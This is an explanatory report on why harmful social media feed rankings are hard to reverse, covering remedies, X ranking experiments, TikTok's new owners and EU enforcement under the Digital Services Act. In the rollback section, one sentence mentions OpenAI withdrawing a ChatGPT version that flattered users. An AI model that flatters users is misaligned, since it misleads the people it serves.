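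Companies that delay face more open-ended liability from lawsuits by individuals and school districts, because each new case brings a new risk. So far the companies have mostly paid to avoid verdicts. They settled with a Kentucky school district for $27 million before its trial in June. According to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), Meta settled in October with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, which left Snap as the only defendant. The last settlement came after jury selection had begun. Bloomberg's sources said Meta paid two teenagers a total of $7 million, as Morris relays in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. Settling early also keeps executives off the witness stand, where lawyers could ask them which repairs they turned down and why.

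## Reversing a failure and checking what remains

By the time a company agrees to change its feed, users have followed new accounts and formed habits, creators have learned what ranks well, and the company's logs have recorded the results. Changing the feed doesn't by itself undo these effects. The table lists the main remedies, roughly from easiest to hardest for the company.

| Remedy | What the company changes | What stays in place |
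|---|---|---|
| Restore the old version | The code and the model | Accounts people followed in the meantime, their habits and the new logs |
| Change weights | How much each predicted action counts | The model's predictions, and creators' habit of writing for the old weights |
| Add demotions | The rank of posts that a classifier picks out | The score that favoured those posts |
| Retrain the model | The predictions | The faulty ranking's logs, if the new model learns from them |
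| Delete learned data | The model and the logs | Followed accounts, tastes and any feedback loop |
| Turn ranking off | The learned order of posts | Followed accounts, creators' strategies and revenue targets |

Restoring the old version works best soon after a bad update, as when OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users within days in 2025. After two years, the old version may depend on inputs that other teams have since removed. Keeping old code available is also risky. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

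Changing a ranking weight is quick, but creators may take longer to respond. Someone who ends every video with a provocative question to attract replies will probably keep doing so until their views drop. The change can still help despite this delay. Misinformation fell when Facebook stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts in 2020.

A demotion can stop working even though nobody has changed it. Under X's August 2026 weights, post A in the opening example scores 0.10 and post B, which is more likely to get replies, scores 0.17. If engineers decide that B is harmful and halve its score to 0.085, A ranks first. But if another team later doubles the weight on replies, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.32, which the demotion halves to 0.16, so B ranks first again.

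### How a repair can cause a new fault

Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that building something quickly creates later. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning creates extra debt because a model's behaviour depends on data as well as code. Engineers can't easily isolate one part of a model, since changing any input can alter how the model uses all the others. Sculley and colleagues called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

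Even correcting an error can do damage. Suppose a spam classifier labels far too many posts as spam, and the ranking model learns to give the label little weight. If engineers fix the classifier, its labels become reliable, but the ranking model will still give them little weight until someone retrains it. In the meantime, more spam may get through than before the fix.

Engineers can also make the problem worse by training a second model to correct the first one's mistakes, and perhaps a third to correct the second's. Improving the first model may then make the whole system less accurate, because the later models still correct errors that the first no longer makes. Sculley and colleagues called this an improvement deadlock.

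Other programs may use a model's output without the model's engineers knowing. Sculley and colleagues called these programs undeclared consumers. Suppose another team at X sends a notification whenever a post scores above 0.15, and post B scores 0.17. If the ranking team cuts the weight on replies from 5 to 1 to discourage arguments, B's score falls to 0.05, and notifications about posts like it stop. The ranking team may learn of this only when the other team asks why fewer people are opening the app, and may then come under pressure to undo the repair.

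*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* draws on engineering experience and doesn't measure how often such problems occur or how long they delay repairs. It describes ways to reduce them, such as restricting access to a model's output and freezing a tested copy of each input. A company that has taken these steps can repair its feed more easily, so some of the difficulty comes from past choices about maintenance. X's newer ranking model should have fewer hand-built inputs that can break, but engineers can't replace a single faulty component as they could in the older system.

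### Retraining on a faulty feed's logs

Suppose 30% of viewers click on a video when the ranking leaves it alone, and 50% when the ranking boosts it. Engineers remove the boost and the true rate returns to 30%. If the model learns equally from each of the past twelve months, then after one month it still predicts

(11 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3) ÷ 12 = 0.48.

After six months the prediction is 0.40, and it takes a year to reach 0.30. The company could speed this up by discarding the old logs, but it would lose accurate information about people's interests. It can't discard only the clicks that the boost caused, because those clicks aren't marked in the logs.

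Deleting the logs and the model achieves little if the boost remains. If the boost grows with the predicted click rate, as in the earlier example of performative prediction, a new model that starts from zero soon climbs back to nearly 50%, because the feedback loop leads it to learn what the old model learned.

Sculley and colleagues suggest either randomising some of what a system shows or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence. Either would give engineers better data for retraining, but only if the company had started doing it before the failure.

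### Switching X's ranking on and off

Turning ranking off altogether is simple in software but hard commercially. In Meta's 2020 experiments, a chronological feed reduced time spent on Facebook by 20%. At the same number of advertisements per minute, Facebook would show 20% fewer advertisements, and its sales teams would miss targets based on the old feed.

The 2023 field experiment on X is the best available evidence on what remains in users' minds and accounts. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed, ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked one. The researchers could therefore test the effects of switching ranking on and, in a separate group, switching it off.

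The first table covers people who started on the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Ranking switched on | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) |
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) |
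| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) |

The second covers people who started on the ranked feed. None of its differences is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Stayed ranked | Ranking switched off | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 80.5% | 78.9% | −1.6 |
| Republican policy priorities | 43.3% | 44.3% | +0.9 |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 23.4% | 22.4% | −1.0 |
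| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 41.0% | 40.2% | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 9.8% | 10.0% | +0.2 |

The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations (SD) in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved people by 0.02 SD (p = 0.45). That p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a 0.12 SD shift back, so a small sample alone doesn't explain the lack of a reversal.

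Switching the ranking on or off had no detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation (−0.004 SD for on, 0.002 SD for off). Well-being didn't change significantly either. The ranking apparently changed some people's views on particular issues without changing which party they supported or how they felt about the other party. Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the change in views, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

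### Followed accounts as a residue

Gauthier and colleagues propose that people follow some of the accounts the ranked feed introduces them to, and that those accounts keep appearing when the ranking is off. Posts from political activists were 27.4% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from news organisations were 58.1% less common. Among the 2,387 participants whose follows the researchers could see, people who had ranking switched on became 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32) more likely to follow conservative activists. People who had it switched off didn't follow noticeably fewer.

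The researchers also used a browser extension to record what participants' chronological feeds contained at the end of the trial. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people whose ranking had been switched on than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed, a relative increase of about 60%. If the first group had gone back to the chronological feed that day, it would still have contained the extra posts. However, only 599 participants across the whole trial ran the extension at that point.

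The accounts people followed may not explain everything that persisted. The share of people following at least one conservative account rose by only 3.7 points, less than the shift on any of the three political questions, although people who already followed such accounts may have followed more. People can also keep believing something after the posts that persuaded them have disappeared. X could ask people to review the accounts they found through recommendations, but it has no comparable way to undo a change of opinion.

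### Why the persistence is still an inference

No participant went from the chronological feed to the ranked one and back during the trial. One group changed when ranking was switched on, and a different group stayed the same when it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues combine the two results to infer that the effects of ranking persist after it is switched off, which is valid only if the two groups respond to a feed in similar ways.

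Participants had chosen their original feeds, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected the results. Those who started on the chronological feed were more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). The results held when the researchers weighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But people who pick the chronological feed may also want more control over what they read, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of that.

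Some accounts of the experiment go further than its design allows, because nobody tested whether people who acquired new following patterns during the trial kept them after returning to a chronological feed. According to Nature Asia's press release *Social sciences* (2026), the effects "are shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed". Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, likewise wrote that the new following patterns endured after people switched back.

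Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) generally praised the study's methods. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid noted that nobody knows whether the effect fades or grows in the long term. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome argued that the ranking promotes whatever is engaging, which happened to be conservative content in this setting. If so, the same ranking could push people in a different direction in another country, and a repair aimed only at conservative posts would not fix the cause.

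The tables contain another hint that the shift persists. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, people who had been switched to it answered much like those who had been on it all along (42.5% versus 43.3% on policy priorities, and 40.9% versus 41.0% on Zelensky). We would expect this if the long-standing users had gone through the same shift earlier and kept it. It could also be a coincidence, since the groups differ in other ways.

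A direct test would switch ranking on for chronological users for seven weeks, switch it off for another seven, and compare them with people who had never switched. The existing trial had about 600 people in each of its two chronological groups, which gave an interval of about four points either side of the estimate for policy priorities. Detecting whether half of the 4.7-point shift remained would require an interval about half as wide, and therefore about 2,400 people in each group.

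X has replaced its ranking model since 2023, so the experiment can't show how today's feed affects people's opinions. The feed still seems to favor right-leaning content, though. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 23.3% more right-leaning content in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one, and no significant difference for left-leaning content. In the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues had found conservative posts 19.9% more common in the ranked feed. The audit used automated accounts and the experiment used real people's feeds, so the two figures don't show whether the tilt has grown.

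### Turning ranking off for everyone

A trial that changes individual feeds can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulates such a change for the Italian debate on Twitter between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines which posts people see, and another determines what they retweet. The researchers fitted both parts to real retweets of politicians and news outlets, then replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one.

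The simulation measured segregation by how far the audiences of these accounts split into separate groups. With everyone on the chronological feed, segregation fell in every simulated month. People also spread their attention over more accounts, though retweets fell modestly. Prompts to think about accuracy and lessons warning about common misinformation tricks left segregation essentially unchanged.

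These results are compatible with experiments on X and Facebook in which switching ranking off had no effect on individual attitudes. Audiences can mix more without any one person changing their mind within seven weeks. But the simulation leaves out some of the lasting effects that matter most here. It holds fixed what politicians and news outlets posted, so they can't adapt to the new feed. It also assumes that nobody retweets an account they didn't retweet the month before, so users can't discover new ones. It tracked real changes in segregation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61.

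Pisani and colleagues also designed a change to the ranking that reduced segregation, broadened attention and increased retweets. It reduced segregation and broadened attention only about a tenth as much as the chronological feed did. If that pattern holds on real platforms, companies could make small improvements without losing engagement but would have to lose some to get most of the benefit.

### Why users can't correct a feed by leaving

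If enough people who dislike a feed stopped using the service, the company would have to respond. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) explains why this pressure may never build up. Its experiments with US college students, whose answers had financial consequences, measured what four weeks of TikTok was worth to a student while everyone else stayed on it, and then what switching it off for the whole campus would be worth.

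According to a summary by Brookings (2026), students valued their own access to TikTok at $55 on average, or $39 if fewer people on campus used it. But users would pay $24 on average to have TikTok shut down for everyone on campus.

We can put the $55 and the $24 on one scale by giving a campus without TikTok a value of zero:

| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses TikTok | $0 |
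| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$24 |
| Everyone uses it except the student | −$24 − $55 = −$79 |

A student who can decide only for herself gets −$24 if she stays and −$79 if she leaves, so she stays. All the students would be better off if they left together. The usual measure of consumer welfare counts only the $55 difference between the last two rows, so by that measure TikTok benefits its users. When Bursztyn and colleagues include the harm to people who don't use a platform, their estimates for both TikTok and Instagram become negative.

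The amounts vary between accounts of the research. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, gives $59 for quitting alone and $28 for a general shutdown, which supports the same conclusion. The averages also don't show how much users differed. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, which describes a 2024 version of the paper, reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because of the platforms.

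One possible objection is that people enjoy imagining a world without any popular technology. The public registration of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, 2025) describes checking this by asking people the same questions about Instagram and about navigation apps such as Google Maps, where missing out socially should matter much less.

The experiments concern whole platforms rather than their rankings. Students might want TikTok gone because of its videos, the time it takes up or the pressure to keep up with friends, and a better ranking would help with only some of these. The participants were also all college students, who may fear missing out more than older users do.

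Still, the result weakens the argument that a feed must be good for people because they keep coming back. It also affects which remedies can work. Time limits and reminders help people who stay on a platform out of habit, but do little for those who have sensibly concluded that being the only one to leave would be worse. A user gives up much less by switching to a chronological feed than by leaving, but someone who switches alone still reads posts written to rank well in everyone else's feeds.

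### YouTube's borderline videos

Some changes to a ranking appear to have worked. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. That December it said that the time US viewers spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average.

The 70% figure is YouTube's own, and YouTube decided which videos counted as borderline. The figure also leaves out viewing that probably persists because of earlier recommendations. If someone subscribed to a conspiracy channel in 2018 because YouTube had recommended it, the videos she watches through that subscription don't count. Suppose she used to watch four hours of borderline videos a month through recommendations and six through subscriptions. Cutting the recommended viewing by 70% leaves 1.2 hours of it, so her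 total falls from 10 hours to 7.2, or by 28%.

Browsing studies later found that most viewers of extreme channels already subscribed to them. This could be because the repair stopped new recommendations but left old subscriptions in place, or because recommendations had never been the main route to these channels. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need equally good records from before 2019 of what people watched and how they came to it.

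### TikTok's new owners

TikTok is a test of whether new owners can change a feed by retraining it. On 22 January 2026, a joint venture with a majority-American board took over TikTok's US service, after years of political concern about its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the company, and Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX hold 15% each. BGR's *TikTok In America Is Now US-Owned With Major Changes Coming* (2026) lists retraining, testing and updating the recommendation algorithm among the venture's tasks. The Hans India's *TikTok Secures Future in US* reports that Oracle has licensed the algorithm and will oversee its retraining on data from US users.

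Those users brought their old habits. They kept the same accounts and, as Techdirt pointed out in July 2026, the same app. Any historical data used for the retraining would also reflect how people behaved under the old ranking, so a new model with the same objective could learn to rank content in much the same way. Matt Navarra, an expert quoted by The Hans India, expected "broadly the same recommendation engine", with short-term tweaks.

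BGR's list of the TikTok venture's tasks covers who controls the data and the code but includes no new goal for the ranking. A change of owner also changes who could bias the feed. Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be no better off if TikTok ended up with allies of President Trump, and Senator Ed Markey called for Congress to investigate the deal's "lack of transparency".

Outsiders could check for a political change in TikTok's recommendations by repeating the 323 test-account runs that Ibrahim and colleagues completed around the 2024 election. New accounts would show what the retrained system offers someone with no history on the app. To find out which effects of the old ranking remain, researchers would also need data from people who used TikTok before January 2026.

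## Choosing among the governance options

A new owner can retrain a feed without changing its goal, and TikTok's US users have no say in either. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many other ways to correct feeds, which address different parts of the problem. Making a company publish data, for example, helps people find a failure but does little about one that managers know about and have decided to keep. The options also have drawbacks. Rules about ranking can affect whose speech reaches an audience, checks on users may require personal data, and a rule that Meta can easily afford to follow may be too expensive for a start-up.

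### Risk assessment and audit

The DSA lets companies design their own feeds but makes them answer for the effects. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five articles matter most here:

- **Article 34** makes these platforms assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including risks from their recommender systems. The risks include harm to elections, public health, children and users' mental well-being. Platforms must also do an assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.
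- **Article 35** requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing the recommender system.
- **Article 36** covers crises. If there is a serious threat to public security or health, the European Commission can require a platform to assess its own contribution and respond.
- **Article 37** makes platforms pay for a yearly independent audit. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to set out how it will make them or justify not doing so.
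- **Article 38** requires at least one option for each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, meaning on personal data about the user.

The first four articles mostly help with finding failures and getting companies to act. They help less with tracing failures to their causes, because a company can describe a risk without running the experiment that would show which part of its ranking system creates the risk.

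If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings, investigates, and sends the company preliminary findings. The company can then read the case file and reply in writing. According to IT-Online, the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides, and can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid a fine by offering commitments that the Commission accepts.

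The Commission has opened such proceedings against both TikTok and Meta:

| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2024 | TikTok | Proceedings opened |
| 16 May 2024 | Meta | Proceedings opened |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings on addictive design |
| April 2026 | Meta | Preliminary findings on under-13s using Facebook and Instagram |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Preliminary findings on addictive design |
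| 24 July 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings on the privacy of minors' accounts |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings on the recommender system |

The Commission's February findings criticised TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission wanted TikTok to change its infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system (The Jakarta Post, *EU tells TikTok to change addictive design*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them. In July the Commission also objected to infinite scroll and autoplay on Meta's services (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). Two weeks later it found that TikTok had let adults view minors' accounts (ABC News, *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book by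 failing to protect privacy*, 2026). In the April case, the Commission faulted Meta's assessment of the risk that children under 13 would get onto its services (Galissaire, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, 2026).

### The case against TikTok's recommender system

The November findings concern the For You feed itself. The Commission objects to a feedback loop in which watching sad videos leads the feed to recommend more of them, until the user is in a "rabbit hole" of similar content. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately picked videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day"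 clips. A moderator could fairly approve each one, because the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds in a row.

An official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm. This is encouraging for regulators, who may be able to show that a feed causes repeated exposure without understanding the model behind it. But showing that the exposure harms people is harder, and the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Outside researchers therefore can't yet check how strong the evidence is, though TikTok can. Amnesty International provides some independent support. Its researchers found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes that work, which TikTok disputes.

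The Commission also says TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but hadn't analysed them properly or protected users well enough. If so, Article 34 partly worked, but TikTok didn't adequately correct the problems it had identified. Investigators found that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

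The European Commission wants TikTok to redesign its feed. Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* lists the Commission's suggestions: rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make user controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works.

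The European Commission had apparently not issued a final decision or fine by the end of November 2026. Its round-up of 30 November still described TikTok as "preliminarily" in breach (European Commission, 2026). *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so a fine of 6% could be about $11 billion. The Commission's December 2025 fine on X was far smaller, at €120 million, and didn't concern X's ranking. It came almost 17 months after the preliminary findings in that case. At the same pace, a decision on TikTok's feed would come in April 2028, more than four years after the proceedings began.

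### Whether the Commission is too slow

Fifty-two members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission's president on 2 September 2026 that US courts had obtained safeguards from Meta faster than the EU had. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered the next day that the US case had taken three years, while the Commission had reached the same preliminary conclusions in two (Eunews). He added that the Commission wouldn't accept a deal with just one or two safety measures, and that Meta and TikTok had offered nothing satisfactory.

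His dates are about right, since the July findings against Meta came 26 months after proceedings opened. But he compared a settlement that Meta has to follow with findings that it can still contest. A better defence of the EU is that it is attempting something harder. The US settlements with Meta and TikTok leave the ranking mostly unchanged, and Commission officials said the November case goes deeper into the recommender system than TikTok's agreement with Alabama.

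Dittmer blames the slow pace on how the DSA works. Platforms write their own risk reports, and regulators then have to prove that the measures are inadequate without clear enough standards to judge them by. More specific rules would help, and a senior Commission official has said that a list of dos and don'ts on child safety could speed up enforcement (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*). But companies can comply with a list and still cause the same harm in a way it doesn't mention.

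The DSA's approach does moderate harm to speech. Although officials say they aren't asking TikTok to remove anything, a feed that breaks up runs of sad videos needs a classifier to identify them, and it may also hide videos by people describing their recovery. Turning off viewing time as a signal avoids this problem because it applies to every subject equally. The DSA does little harm to competition because small services are exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

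### Explicit signals and surveys

Governments could instead require, or companies could choose, a different objective for the ranking. The Commission's suggestion about viewing time is one example. Suppose a feed adds a point to a topic for every 10 seconds a user watches it, and subtracts 5 points when she taps "not interested". She taps the button on one diet video, then watches the next ten for 20 seconds each. The topic's score drops from 0 to −5, then rises to

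−5 + 10 × 2 = 15.

The feed now treats diet videos as a favourite topic. TikTok's real formula is surely more complicated, but this one would produce the pattern the Commission describes, in which the button works for a while and then stops. If the formula ignored viewing time, the score would stay at −5.

Choosing videos by what people tap and request, instead of how long they watch, has two weaknesses. Many people rarely tap anything, so the feed would have less data about them and might show them duller videos. People can also ask for things that hurt them, and someone with an eating disorder may well request diet videos. A live trial could measure both problems by no longer using viewing time to choose videos for a random group, then tracking how often they see long runs of similar videos and how they feel about the feed.

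There is better evidence for ranking by predicted survey answers, which raised both viewers' ratings and engagement on Meta's Reels. But using surveys can correct a wrong objective without preventing a collective harm. For example, Milli and colleagues' survey-based ranking left hostility towards the other political side about the same.

Someone also has to choose the survey questions. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), Stray and others propose letting affected people help choose the values a system should serve, and measuring whether it serves those values. A company can do this voluntarily with little risk to speech or competition, but the risk to speech is much greater if a government writes the questions.

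### Rewarding approval across divides

Ovadya and Thorburn, in *Bridging Systems* (2023), describe ranking that tries to increase trust and understanding between opposing groups. One simple version favours posts that both sides like. Multiplying the two groups' approval rates does this, because a low rate on either side pulls the whole score down:

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Product |
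|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing politician | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Report on a local flood | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0.20 |

The attack wins on average approval, but the flood report wins by a wide margin when the rates are multiplied.

X already uses a more elaborate version of this idea in Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. The method can therefore run on a large network, but choosing notes is easier than ranking a whole feed because a note has a single purpose that its raters know.

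The evidence for bridging is weaker in live feeds. Taken together, the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge slightly reduced polarisation, but the one closest to bridging, which added posts that both parties should find valuable, had no significant effect on its own. So the trial is better evidence for changing the feed in general than for bridging.

Bridging can also overlook people outside the groups it compares. If 60% of each party's supporters enjoy a joke about a small religious minority, the joke scores 0.36 and beats both posts in the table, whatever the minority thinks. It can also limit the reach of unpopular causes. A campaign for same-sex marriage in 1990 would have had little support in either party, so a strict bridging feed would have shown it to few people. These are good reasons to use bridging as one part of a score and to be wary of a law that imposes it.

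### Published holdouts

Another option is to require companies to publish their feeds' long-term effects on users but let them choose the design, even one that maximises watch time. *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms disclose what goes into their rankings, offer feeds designed for users' long-term benefit, and run long-term holdouts and publish the results.

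The EU alone has enough users for sensitive tests. TikTok has 170 million there, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). If it kept a holdout of 1% of them, or 1.7 million people, on a different feed and 2% of that group answered a survey, it would have 34,000 answers. With as many answers from the comparison group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of √(15.7/34,000), or about 0.021 standard deviations. The effects of ranking changes rarely exceed 0.05 standard deviations, so the test could detect effects below that level. The holdout would still miss spillover, unless TikTok gave some whole countries or regions the other feed.

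TikTok's history shows the ethical problem with holdouts. Martin relays a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which revealed that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. Bell (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment that held back an algorithm safety* that US senators demanded an explanation in August 2026. One case can't show whether the changes would have made a difference, but few parents would knowingly have accepted that risk for their child.

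A company can run a holdout without withholding protections by keeping every safety feature on for both groups and withholding only changes meant to increase engagement, such as a new weight on replies. It could also exclude minors and stop early if one group is clearly worse off. But the company would then learn less about whether its safety features work in the long run, and about the users regulators worry about most.

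Publishing holdout results would mainly make failures easier to find, and it could also help trace them to their causes if companies tested changes separately. It wouldn't force anyone to act, but executives would find it harder to reject a repair if the public had seen the same results.

### What the 0.2% figure shows

Article 38 lets EU users switch to a feed without profiling, but apparently very few TikTok users do. An unnamed Commission official told POLITICO that the share was 0.2%. Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”* and 24 Chasa's *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите* both repeat the figure from that report, so it has one source, although a well-placed one, since the investigators had TikTok's internal data. Neither article specifies the period, or whether the figure includes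 people who tried the other feed and switched back.

If the figure applies to all 170 million EU users, about 340,000 people use the non-personalised feed. There are at least three possible reasons why so few do:

- Most people prefer personalised videos.
- They don't know about the option or can't easily find it.
- The alternative is poor. Without profiling, TikTok fills the feed with videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world, which may suit almost nobody.

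On X, where the chronological feed is one tap away, 24% of surveyed US users said in 2023 that they were on it. The comparison is rough, because the figure is self-reported and the feed shows accounts users chose to follow. But it suggests that the alternative feed's design and its place in the app both matter a lot.

TikTok could test whether people prefer personalised videos or just keep the default by putting a random group of users on the non-personalised feed and letting them switch back with one tap. If nearly everyone switched back within a week, most people do prefer personalised videos. If half of them stayed, the default would explain much of the 0.2%. TikTok could also ask a second group to choose between the two feeds, with neither selected in advance, to see how many people want the non-personalised feed once they know about it.

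The 0.2% uptake shows that the option to turn off personalisation, as TikTok currently offers it, protects hardly anyone. The other 99.8% may not be happy with the For You feed, and better controls could still be valuable, since many people who want fewer diet videos still want personalised ones.

### Ranking by someone else

In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed letting users choose among ranking services, which it called middleware. The platform would still store the posts, but a separate organisation would filter, label or rank them. A user could pick a ranking run by a newspaper, a university or a church, and change it at any time. The group was mainly worried about political power. It wanted to stop a few companies from deciding which views reach the public, without giving that power to a government.

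Letting users choose among competing ranking services would make failures much easier to detect and reverse. Users who disliked a ranking could switch services in seconds instead of having to persuade the platform to act. A bad weight at one of ten equally popular services would affect only a tenth of users, and researchers could compare the services. Outside researchers have already used browser extensions to reorder live feeds, though only on computers and for users they had recruited.

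Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, supported the idea but raised several practical problems in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, including how the services would process so many posts, who would pay them, how they would share the cost of moderation, and how they would protect privacy. Privacy may be the hardest problem. If Anna chooses an outside service to rank her Facebook feed, the service has to read posts that her friend Ben shared only with friends, and Ben never agreed to that. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, got data on tens of millions of Facebook users largely because an app could collect information about its users' friends. Ranking only public posts would avoid this problem but leave out much of Facebook. Ranking on Anna's own phone would also avoid it, but would limit how large the model can be.

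Letting people choose their rankings could also leave collective harms in place or make them worse. People might pick rankings that flatter their own side, as the feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' preferences largely did. Responsibility would be more divided, because the platform could blame the ranking service for a harmful recommendation and the service could blame the platform for hosting the post.

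Open protocols go further by letting separate apps share the same network, just as people with different email providers can write to each other. On Bluesky, a network built on such a protocol, anyone can run a feed. When a user opens it, the feed's server returns a list of posts, and the app fetches and displays them. A user can in principle switch providers and keep the accounts she follows. This weakens the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among TikTok users, who stay partly because leaving alone means missing out, but it doesn't help people whose friends are all still on TikTok. Open networks also make it easier for strangers to copy public posts, so users can't be sure that a deleted post is gone.

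### Staged launches and tested reversals

Correcting a feed is hard once people depend on it, so some proposals would catch failures earlier. In a staged launch, a company gives a new ranking to a few users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. For example, a network with 100 million users could launch a ranking to everyone at once, or to 1% of users for four weeks, then 10% for four weeks, then everyone. The table gives the total exposure to a faulty ranking in millions of user-weeks (one user-week is one person using the ranking for a week).

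| | Fault found after 10 weeks | Fault found after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to everyone at once | 1,000 | 10,400 |
| Staged launch | 4 + 40 + 200 = 244 | 4 + 40 + 9,600 = 9,644 |

Staging prevents 76% of the exposure if the fault appears within ten weeks, but only 7% if it takes two years. It therefore protects well against malfunctions but poorly against slow harms, which are the main concern of the argument about embedded learning systems. Expanding country by country instead of to random users would help a little more, because some of the spillover would appear in the first country.

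A way to revert is tested if engineers have practised restoring the old ranking and know that it still works. This is a small burden compared with a crisis. The company would also need a record of which follows came from recommendations, so that it could deal with the accounts people followed while the new ranking was in use.

Neither measure affects speech or privacy much, and companies already do both to some extent. A regulator could require them without seeing any posts.

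### Approval before deployment

The most demanding option is to make companies prove that a change is safe before they launch it, as drug makers do. The DSA has a weak version of this in Article 34, and one case suggests it can work quickly. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for tasks such as watching videos, because TikTok had launched the rewards programme without first assessing its risks. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and about three and a half months after the case opened it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. A new rewards programme is much easier to give up than a recommender system the business depends on, which is a reason to act early.

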